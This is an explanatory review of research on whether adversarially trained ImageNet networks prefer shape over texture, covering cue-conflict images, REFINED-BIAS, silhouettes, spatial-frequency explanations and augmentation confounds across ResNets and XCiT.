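Removing a cue from a picture tests how much a network relies on that cue. To test whether a network prefers shape or texture, an experimenter keeps both and makes them disagree, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) built the standard set of such images, known as the cue-conflict test, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) then ran the test on standard and robust networks in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. The standard networks followed the shape about 25% of the time, and the robust ones about 67%.

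### How the cue-conflict test works

The test has 16 categories: animals (bears, birds, cats, dogs and elephants), vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and household objects (bottles, chairs, clocks, keyboards, knives and ovens). For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten pictures of a single object on a white background to supply shapes, and three pictures to supply textures. The animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while the textures for man-made objects showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four standard networks classified correctly.

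Style transfer then merges one picture of each type. An algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until the activations it produces in a trained network resemble those for the object picture, and the correlations between the network's feature channels resemble those for the texture picture. Matching the activations keeps the object picture's layout, and matching the correlations brings in the surface pattern. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The two categories are the same in 80 of them and conflict in the other 1,200.

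ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, so the experimenter converts their output to the 16 categories. If an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Shape bias is the fraction of these shape and texture answers that are shape answers, and any other answer is excluded.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, with no instruction to favour either cue, and had a shape bias of 95.9%. The standard networks scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). The architecture does not make this preference for texture inevitable, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings reached 81%.

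The score also depends on how the images are made. When Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment that filled an object's silhouette with another class's texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias weakened. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias rose in every model tested as the background texture became less noticeable. Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer spreads texture over the whole background, that the textures contain pieces of contour, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, add that the images contain far more texture than natural ones. These problems make it hard to tell whether a standard network prefers texture in ordinary photographs, but they matter less when comparing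 two networks on the same images.

### Three architectures, each trained both ways

Chen and colleagues tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They trained a robust version of each on ImageNet, using seven-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and compared it with a standard version downloaded from PyTorch.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Shape bias, standard | Shape bias, robust |
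|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 43.6% | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 22.2% | 70.4% |

Low accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the change. The standard AlexNet was about as accurate on clean images as the robust ResNet-50, but its shape bias was 44 points lower. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Chen and colleagues did not train the standard networks alongside the robust ones and had no undertrained control. Standard networks also vary, and the AlexNet that Geirhos and colleagues tested, from a different library, scored 42.9%, nearly 17 points above this one. Variation of that size could not account for the effect of adversarial training, which is at least 39 points in the table.

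### Pictures that both networks classify correctly

Chen and colleagues also altered ordinary ImageNet pictures. For each architecture, they used only the validation pictures that both versions classified correctly, so both started at 100% accuracy. This left 17,693 pictures for AlexNet, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50.

They scrambled the pictures on the same 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids that Zhang and Zhu used and averaged the three results. To remove texture, they repainted pictures in random styles, reduced them to pure black and white, or replaced them with a black silhouette of the object on white.

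| Network | Scrambled | Stylised | Black-and-white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 34.59% | 6.31% | 20.08% | 7.72% |
| AlexNet, robust | 16.92% | 9.11% | 35.25% | 9.30% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 49.74% | 13.74% | 43.48% | 10.17% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 31.15% | 12.54% | 44.55% | 24.12% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 58.04% | 10.68% | 16.96% | 3.95% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 34.46% | 15.62% | 53.89% | 22.30% |

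Scrambling hurt all three robust networks much more than the standard ones, in line with what Zhang and Zhu had found on smaller datasets. Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three types of texture-less image, but the robust GoogLeNet did 1.2 points worse than the standard one on stylised pictures. With more than 20,000 pictures, that gap is unlikely to come from the choice of pictures. GoogLeNet's gain on black-and-white pictures and AlexNet's gain on silhouettes were only small, at under two points each.

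ResNet-50's large gain on the black-and-white test is partly due to an unusually weak standard network, which scored 27 points below the standard GoogLeNet (on a somewhat different set of pictures). Comparing only one pair of networks per architecture can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the peculiarities of individual networks.

Using only pictures that both versions classify correctly also favours the standard network. The 27,343 pictures for ResNet-50 are about 94% of those the robust version classifies correctly, but only 72% of those the standard version does. The set therefore keeps nearly all of the robust network's borderline successes and probably drops many of the standard network's. This could account for part of the standard network's lead on scrambled pictures, and it makes the robust network's lead on silhouettes more convincing.

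The silhouette scores need a different caution, because Chen and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell anywhere within the right one of 16 categories, whereas the other tests required the exact class out of 1,000. Some of the 16 categories, such as birds, contain many ImageNet classes. A network that tended to label any dark blob as some kind of bird would get most bird silhouettes right. Scores for individual categories would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues give only the overall figures.

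Black-and-white pictures and silhouettes also have the strongest possible contrast. Another test in the same study used ImageNet-C, which contains ordinary pictures damaged in 15 ways. Two of these, fog and reduced contrast, leave outlines in place but make them fainter. The robust ResNet-50 kept 3.7% of its correct answers in fog and 3.4% at reduced contrast, compared with 64.5% and 61.5% for the standard one. A network that simply recognised outlines should not lose this many correct answers. The robust networks' advantage on texture-less pictures may therefore depend on strong contrast as well as on shape, which would also explain why their gains were smaller on stylised pictures. In Zhang and Zhu's saturation tests, robust networks likewise gained from raised contrast and lost from lowered contrast.

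### Smoother filters

Chen and colleagues then examined the networks' filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. The layer records how strongly each patch of the input matches each filter. They measured how jagged a filter is by its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights.

Suppose two filters each cover a row of four pixels, a smooth one with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and a jagged one with weights (1, −1, 1, −1). Their total variations are 2 and 6, respectively. A broad edge with brightness (1, 1, 0, 0) produces a response of 2 from the smooth filter and 0 from the jagged one. A fine pattern with brightness (1, 0, 1, 0) produces 0 from the smooth filter and 2 from the jagged one. An attacker who adds a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel can therefore change the jagged filter's output but not the smooth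 one's.

Averaged over the convolutional layers, total variation fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, although the filters in the first layer became smoother. By this measure, robust networks have smoother filters in two of the three architectures. Total variation also shrinks when all the weights shrink, so part of the drop could reflect smaller weights.

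Chen and colleagues propose that smooth filters block pixel noise. When they added Gaussian noise to the pictures, the first layer's outputs became rougher in the standard AlexNet but hardly changed in the robust one. But noise that is independent at each pixel passes through the two example filters equally strongly, because their weight vectors have the same length. The smooth filter also picks up the broad edge, so its signal stands out better from the noise.

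The accuracy figures support the proposal only for AlexNet, so smooth filters are evidently not enough to make a network tolerate noise. With Gaussian noise, the robust AlexNet kept 56.0% of its correct answers and the standard one kept 10.8%. The robust GoogLeNet also had smoother filters, but it kept only 26.6%, compared with 56.4% for the standard version. The robust ResNet-50 kept 33.6% and the standard one 45.7%.

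### Simpler units

Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection to find out what individual channels respond to. The method compares the area where a channel is active with areas that people have labelled as a particular concept, such as a dog. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a channel is active over 300 pixels, a dog covers 500 and the two share 200, the score is 200/600, or 0.33. The method names each channel after the highest-scoring of about 1,400 concepts.

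Adversarial training shifted channels from detecting objects and parts towards detecting colours and textures. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer object detectors for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky. Its channels also responded to an average of 22.4 concepts each, compared with 26.1 in the standard version.

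A network can gain texture detectors while its preference moves towards shape. The label "texture" includes simple patterns such as stripes and bands, and a channel that responds to stripes can also respond to the edge of a table. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, without adversarial training, also had a strong shape bias and more colour and texture detectors. After further training on ordinary ImageNet pictures, it returned to a texture bias and lost some of those detectors. A network with many low-level detectors therefore doesn't necessarily classify by texture.

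Chen and colleagues tested this by switching off AlexNet's channels one at a time and counting how many shape and texture answers changed on the cue-conflict images. In the standard network, switching off a texture detector changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust network the two counts were about equal, and Chen and colleagues conclude that its channels have no strong bias toward shape or texture.

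The counts don't support that conclusion, because the networks gave shape and texture answers in different proportions. The standard AlexNet gave about 2.8 texture answers for every shape answer, so switching off a channel that mattered equally to both would change about 2.8 times as many texture answers. The robust AlexNet gave about 1.9 shape answers for every texture answer, so the equal counts there mean that switching off a texture detector changed a larger fraction of the texture answers than of the shape answers. The experiment does show that texture detectors contribute to both kinds of answer.

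Chen and colleagues also suggest that channels that respond to fewer concepts give an attacker fewer ways to manipulate them. They did not test this, and the number of named concepts that activate a channel is weak evidence of how many pixel changes could distort its response.

### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Shape bias counts only the answers that match the image's shape or texture, so a classifier that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one that gives 80% and 20%.

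Shape bias can rise even when a network gets worse at recognising shapes. Suppose a standard network gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers on 1,000 images, for a shape bias of 25%. After adversarial training, it gives 150 shape answers and 75 texture answers, for a shape bias of 67%. The network now recognises fewer shapes than before and has mostly stopped recognising textures. These counts are invented, but the two percentages match the averages that Chen and colleagues found.

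Their results rule this case out. They report that between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 images entered the ratio, depending on the network, so each network's answers matched neither cue on 27% to 44% of the images. They don't say which figure belongs to which network. The assumption least favourable to their conclusion is that the robust ResNet-50 had 669 usable answers and the standard one had 877. The robust network then gave 471 shape answers (70.4% of 669), which is 39% of all the images, and the standard network gave 195 (22.2% of 877), which is 16%. The same calculation gives at least 36% for the robust AlexNet and at most 19% for the standard one, and at least 37% for the robust GoogLeNet and at most 18% for the standard one.

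Texture answers also fell. For ResNet-50, they dropped from 43% of all images to 22%, even under the assumption least favourable to that claim. These bounds treat the published shares as proportions of all usable images. If Chen and colleagues averaged over the 16 categories instead, the figures would shift somewhat, but probably not enough to eliminate differences this large. Robust networks therefore name the shape more often on these images.

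### Unequal cues and restricted labels

Giving more shape answers does not necessarily mean that the networks recognise shape better in general. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in the cue-conflict images, people named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, and they often disagreed with one another about the texture. Style transfer gives no control over how much of each cue survives. In one image, an elephant texture has made a keyboard's shape unrecognisable.

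People's near-total shape bias may partly reflect their inability to identify some textures, which complicates comparing them with networks. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group to answer with the texture, that group still showed a substantial shape bias. The comparison between standard and robust networks is safer, but it applies only to the kind of textures that style transfer produces. If robust networks ignore those textures because the patterns are faint or fine, the networks might still use bolder ones.

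Restricting the answers to 16 categories can also change the result. If a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit", which isn't among the 16, and its second is "cat", its answer may be counted as "cat". Kim and colleagues report that standard convolutional networks averaged 4% accuracy on the shapes and 21% on the textures when all 1,000 labels were available, compared with 20% and 30% when only the 16 categories were. The shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 differed little, at 19% with all the labels and 22% with the 16 categories.

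Converting ImageNet class probabilities into category scores can distort the result. Chen and colleagues scored each category by averaging the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in it. If a category contains 100 classes and a network puts 90% of its probability on one of them, the category scores 0.9%, which is lower than the score of a single-class category with a probability of 1%. Robust and standard networks may spread their probabilities differently, so this rule could affect them unequally.

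### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them to fill the picture. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

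No image contains two conflicting cues. The score for each cue depends on how highly the network ranks the correct label among all its labels:

score = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

The score that Kim and colleagues call sensitivity is the average of 1 divided by the correct label's rank. If the correct label comes first, second and hundredth on three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be 33% and would count the second and third images as equally wrong.

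They tested 32 versions of ResNet-50, including twelve with adversarial training on ImageNet:

| Training | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| ℓ2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2, 5 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
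| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 has the same architecture, norm and budget as Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50. Adversarial training with these settings raised the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images from 22% to 70%, but on REFINED-BIAS the shape and texture scores both fell by about the same amount, and shape's share of the total stayed at about 50%. REFINED-BIAS can detect training that favours shape, since a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet pictures scored 0.73 on shape and 0.51 on texture.

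Differences between neighbouring budgets may not be caused by the budgets themselves. The shape score fell from 0.67 to 0.51 when the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.05 to 0.1, which seems too large a drop for such a small change in the attack. Separate training runs probably differ by this much anyway, and the published confidence intervals don't capture that variation because they cover only the choice of images. Kim and colleagues also don't list a network trained with the same recipe and a budget of zero as a baseline. The lower scores at large budgets may partly reflect a general loss of accuracy, since Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 lost 18 points even on ordinary pictures.

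Kim and colleagues compared all twelve networks with the standard one and found a significant difference in shape preference on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005) but not on their own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.49). They count this in favour of REFINED-BIAS because they had assumed that training on imperceptible changes should not affect preference. But the test is supposed to find out whether it does. The relabelling experiments showed that imperceptible changes can teach a network to classify photographs, so there was little reason to assume that training against them would leave its use of cues unchanged.

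The null result also depends on which categories are used. With less distinctive categories, the same comparison for the adversarially trained networks was significant (p = 0.006), although that version of the benchmark failed to detect training designed to favour shape.

### Which of Chen and colleagues' conclusions survive

These objections do not apply to the scrambled pictures, which use neither style transfer nor the ratio. All three robust networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks when the parts of a picture were moved, so they do depend more on spatial arrangement. The size of the difference is less certain, because the choice of pictures favoured the standard networks and Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the seams between tiles reduced accuracy.

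The silhouette results don't use the ratio either, but they seem to conflict with the line drawing results in REFINED-BIAS. The robust ResNet-50 recognised far more silhouettes than the standard one, while robust ResNet-50s trained at similar or larger budgets did worse than the standard network on line drawings. This is probably because a silhouette is a large filled area, while a line drawing contains only thin contours. Zhang and Zhu's robust network also failed on pictures reduced to fine detail and thin edges. If this explanation is right, robust networks use an object's broad form much more than its outline. None of these studies tested it directly by comparing the same networks on filled and outlined versions of the same objects.

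The texture scores also suggest that robust networks still use some texture. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50's texture score was 0.50, only slightly below the standard network's 0.57. The patches in REFINED-BIAS come from objects chosen for their striking surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and a cheetah's spots are bold enough that a small attack can't erase them. Robust networks may therefore ignore the weaker textures that style transfer produces but still recognise coarse, high-contrast ones.

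The rise in shape bias from 25% to 67% is too large to be an artefact of the missing answers. Robust networks choose shape over texture much more often than standard networks do when the two compete in cue-conflict images. This does not show that they recognise shapes better when no texture competes. For ResNet-50, tests with silhouettes give good evidence of better shape recognition, but tests with line drawings give none. AlexNet's silhouette gain was under two points, so its higher shape bias may come mainly from a weaker response to texture.

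## The same tests across attack norms, architectures and training recipes

Chen and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and only one attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested standard and robust versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 (a ResNet-50 with wider layers). The robust versions of each covered nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They also tested XCiT, a type of vision transformer, using robust models of three sizes with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and a standard model of one size.

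The networks sorted 17 sets of altered images into 16 everyday categories. Twelve sets contain photographs with changes such as rotation, noise or low contrast. The other five are edge drawings, silhouettes, sketches, stylised pictures and the cue-conflict images. Between four and ten people had classified each set in a laboratory. For sets with several levels of severity, the scores are averages over the levels at which people classified more than 20% of the images correctly.

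| Images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, ℓ2 3 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 4/255 | XCiT-S12, standard | XCiT-S12, ℓ∞ 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict, shape named | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.0% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 31.9% | 87.1% |
| Stylised | 34.4% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 48.8% | 47.1% |
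| Low contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine detail only (high-pass) | 33.7% | 26.2% | 30.7% | 69.8% | 37.0% | 46.4% |
| Blurred (low-pass) | 39.0% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 39.8% | 56.1% |
| Noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 26.3% | 55.6% | 40.5% | 55.4% |
| Mean of all 17 sets | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 68.9% | 60.6% | – |

The first row gives shape answers as a share of all images, which avoids the main weakness of the shape-bias ratio. The percentages fit a total of 1,280 images, so they probably include the 80 images whose shape and texture agree. Even if the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 got all 80 right and the standard one got none, the ℓ2-trained network would still have named the shape on 40% of the conflicting images, compared with 19% for the standard one. Network size made almost no difference. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the three ResNets scored between 43.3% and 44.3%, although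 their clean accuracies ranged from 53.1% to 66.9%.

### Silhouettes, edge drawings and faint pictures

Geirhos and colleagues made the silhouettes and edge drawings from the same 160 photographs, so comparing results on the two sets helps with a question that Chen and colleagues' results left open. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 recognised 20 more silhouettes than the standard one, but only three more edge drawings. We would expect this if adversarial training makes a network better at using an object's broad, filled form but not its outline. People did better on the edge drawings than on the silhouettes, while every network did much worse.

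However, the advantage on silhouettes depends on the network. At the same ℓ2 budget, ResNet-18 gained 19 percentage points and WideResNet-50-2 gained only three, mostly because the wider network's standard version was already better. XCiT-S12 gained two points on silhouettes and lost nearly six on edge drawings. With 160 images per set, changes of a few points could easily be chance.

Low contrast greatly reduced the accuracy of every robust network. Standard networks recognised low-contrast pictures better than people did, but robust ones recognised them much worse. Robust networks also lost accuracy on noisy and rotated pictures. They gained accuracy on one set in which a program jumbles local structure but keeps the general layout. With ℓ2 training, ResNet-50 rose from 49.1% to 66.1% and XCiT-S12 from 55.1% to 66.5%, both above the human score of 60.8%.

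Adversarial training didn't help on average across all 17 sets, but it did bring the networks' mistakes closer to people's. Error consistency measures how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies would predict. It rose from 17.9% to 23.9% in the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 and from 19.5% to 24.1% in XCiT-S12, so most of the gap to perfect agreement remained.

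### Two norms at matched accuracy

All the ResNets came from the standard and robust ImageNet networks that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained and released publicly with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Gavrikov and Keuper report in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) that the robust ResNet-50s in that release share all their training settings except those of the attack. The release also includes a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe and a budget of zero, the control missing from Chen and colleagues' comparison. Its shape bias is 0.21. Shape bias never falls as the ℓ2 budget grows, reaching 0.28 at 0.1, 0.41 at 0.5 and 0.69 at 5.

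To compare norms, Gavrikov and colleagues paired budgets that give roughly the same clean accuracy. The later study gives the shape bias of each ResNet-50 in those pairs:

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Shape bias | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 0.28 | 0.5/255 | 73.7% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 70.4% | 0.48 | 1/255 | 72.0% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 0.65 | 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.62 |
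| 5 | 56.1% | 0.69 | 8/255 | 54.5% | 0.72 |

In every pair, the network with the lower clean accuracy has the higher shape bias, whichever norm it was trained on, so the norm seems to matter little for shape bias. Matching the attacks by size would give different pairs, because by the square-root rule, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 6, twice the ℓ2 budget paired with it here.

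Low accuracy alone doesn't produce the shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning (MoCo v3, after 100 epochs) had 68.9% clean accuracy but a shape bias of only 0.30.

The norm had more effect on some of the other image sets. WideResNet-50-2 did better on high-pass images after ℓ∞ training and better on low-pass images after ℓ2 training. The first result may be because a thin, strong edge covers few pixels, so an ℓ2 attacker can erase it more easily than an ℓ∞ attacker can. But the gap was under three points, and neither study tested this explanation.

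### Is it a matter of spatial frequency?

Gavrikov and colleagues propose a two-part explanation based on spatial frequency. First, attacks are too small to change the mix of slow and rapid variation in the training images, so adversarial training in effect supplies more images with the usual mix. They argue that this hurts accuracy on images with an unusual mix, such as low-contrast ones. Second, robust networks learn to ignore the rapid variation that attacks exploit and rely instead on slower variation, which carries global shape.

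The first part fits the results only loosely. According to the paper, phase-scrambled images have an unusual mix, yet the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 did better on them than the standard one (53.8% compared with 49.1%). It did worse than the standard model on false-colour images, which have a normal mix (90.7% compared with 95.6%).

Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements complicate the second part too. Their low-frequency score is a network's average accuracy on pictures at four levels of blur, divided by its clean accuracy. The score rises from 0.62 for the network trained without attacks to 0.76 for the one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Multiplying each score by the network's clean accuracy gives average accuracies on blurred pictures of 47% and 48%. The robust network therefore recognises about as many blurred pictures as the standard one, and its score is higher because it recognises fewer sharp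 ones. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 0.81 but a low-frequency score of 0.56, so a network can prefer shape without being especially good at recognising blurred pictures.

### The two XCiT networks had different recipes

The ResNet comparison changes only the attack, but the XCiT comparison also changes the training recipe. The robust XCiTs came from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022), which used only weak augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). It also set weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to 0.5 and raised the attack budget gradually over the first ten epochs.

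The standard XCiT-S12 came from a public model library. Its clean accuracy of 81.97% matches the 82.0% that *XCiT* (2021) reports for the original network. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original training recipe blends pairs of images (MixUp), pastes patches of one image into another (CutMix), applies random distortions (RandAugment) and erases random rectangles. It uses a weight decay of 0.05, a tenth of the value used for the robust networks.

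Any difference between the two networks could therefore come from the attack, the recipe or both. This matters most where the XCiT and ResNet results differ. Accuracy on stylised pictures rose by 7 to 9 points in the robust ResNet-50s but fell by 9 in XCiT-S12, and accuracy on high-pass pictures fell by 3 to 8 points in ResNet-50 and by 33 in XCiT-S12. Gavrikov and colleagues treat these as differences between architectures, but heavy augmentation may explain why the standard XCiT did so well.

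Results on stylised pictures provide some evidence against that. Ten ResNet-50s trained with modern recipes, many of which mix pictures in the same way, scored between 34.8% and 42.9%, compared with 37.1% for the original recipe. Heavy augmentation doesn't reliably help a ResNet-50 on these pictures, though a transformer may respond differently.

Settling this would require standard and adversarially trained networks, each trained with both the heavy and the light recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues trained all four combinations for XCiT-S12, but measured accuracy rather than the use of shape or texture. With standard training, the heavy recipe scored 80.5% and the light one 79.0%. With adversarial training, the heavy recipe scored 71.7% on clean images and 28.7% under AutoAttack, while the light one scored 72.3% and 41.8%. Gavrikov and colleagues tested only a standard network trained with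 the heavy recipe and a robust one trained with the light recipe.

Other comparisons of ready-made networks could have the same problem, because the best standard network and the best robust one may well have been trained with different augmentation schemes. In all four architectures that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, heavy augmentation helped standard training and hurt adversarial training. In ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, adversarial training with the heavy recipe gave only 0.08% accuracy.

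### How far augmentation alone moves shape bias

Augmentation can change shape bias almost as much as strong adversarial training does. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet without any attacker and added one change at a time:

| Cumulative change | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | ImageNet accuracy |
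|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + random noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

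The last network names the shape more than three times as often as the first. Its shape bias is close to that of the robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, but its clean accuracy is 71.1%, about eight points higher.

Cropping had the largest single effect. Ordinary training may crop a picture to as little as 8% of its area, which often leaves only a patch of an animal's fur. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this makes global shape a less reliable cue than texture. In a separate test, replacing random crops with center crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. They also found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy when they changed the learning rate and weight decay, which is another reason to worry about the tenfold difference in weight decay between the two XCiTs.

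Convolution doesn't seem to cause the texture bias. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 20.2% for one that uses local attention in place of every convolution.

Standard networks also contain information about shape. A linear classifier trained on the activations in ResNet-50's last convolutional block recovered the shape of cue-conflict images 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to recover than texture. Adversarial training might therefore raise shape bias partly by changing how the final layers weigh information that a standard network already computes. Running the same linear classifiers on matched standard and robust networks would test this.

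Adversarial training reliably raises shape bias in Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50s, but other training methods can also raise it without making the networks as robust. A network trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had a shape bias of 0.52 and scored 40.4% under a weak ℓ∞ attack of 0.5/255. The network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 had a similar shape bias, 0.48, but scored 64.4% under the same attack. A network trained on images with random noise had a shape bias of 0.51 and scored 48.3%.

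Training recipes can also raise one measure and lower another. A modern recipe improved Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 on shuffled images, but two modern recipes in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection lowered ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.21 to 0.17 and 0.13.

### Why pooled correlations can vanish or reverse

Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that preferring shape makes networks generalise better. If so, shape bias should predict accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this in 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. They measured each network's shape bias, its use of low and high spatial frequencies, and its critical band, which is measured with noise. They compared these measures with accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary ImageNet-like pictures, corrupted or unusually hard ones, renditions such as sketches and cartoons, and pictures altered by a weak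 attack. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

Fifteen of the 48 networks form the adversarial group (one of them has a budget of zero), and their trends often differ from everyone else's. Accuracy on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C is one example. As the ℓ2 budget rises from 0 to 5, shape bias rises from 0.21 to 0.69 and accuracy falls from 40.9% to 30.7%. Among networks trained with augmentation, DeepAugment has a shape bias of 0.39 and 54.4% accuracy, and adding AugMix raises these to 0.52 and 59.5%. In the first group more shape bias goes with worse accuracy, and in these two networks it goes with better accuracy. Put them all on one graph and the trends partly cancel. (The two augmented networks are hand-picked, and the non-adversarial networks as a whole showed no significant correlation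 here.)

Pooling the networks can also create a correlation between shape bias and robustness. The networks that did best under attack were all adversarially trained, and adversarial training also raises shape bias. A correlation across all 48 networks could therefore simply reflect which ones were adversarially trained.

Even after splitting the groups, correlations can mislead. Within the adversarial group, accuracy on artistic renditions rises from 35.8% with no attack to 39.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, then falls to 33.1% at 5. A rank correlation can completely miss a rise and fall like this. Because the budget controls shape bias, clean accuracy and robustness at once, a correlation between any two of them is weak evidence that one causes the other.

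Across all 48 networks, shape bias was most clearly associated with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-like pictures. Hermann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the augmentations for a single architecture, but across 16 architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate networks had more shape bias. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal with cue-conflict images, but on their own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, stronger shape preference was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

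*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* repeats its analysis on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, in the supplement and reports results in line with those for ResNet-50. The transformers come from five sources that vary augmentation, self-supervised learning and optimisation, but none was adversarially trained. The results support the general point that these biases predict generalisation poorly, but don't show how adversarial training affects transformers.

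### One set of robust ResNets in several studies

Both of Gavrikov's studies took their robust ResNets from the release by Salman and colleagues. Kim and colleagues cite the same release, which contains a network for each of their twelve budgets, so they almost certainly tested the same ResNet-50s. The studies' agreement that robust ResNet-50s favour shape on cue-conflict images therefore mainly confirms that the test gives consistent results. They aren't three separate demonstrations that adversarial training has this effect, because any peculiarity of that one training recipe would appear in all of them.

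Kim and colleagues' statistically significant result on cue-conflict images comes from twelve networks that share a training recipe and differ only in the attack. This result is good evidence about that family of networks but weaker evidence about adversarial training in general.

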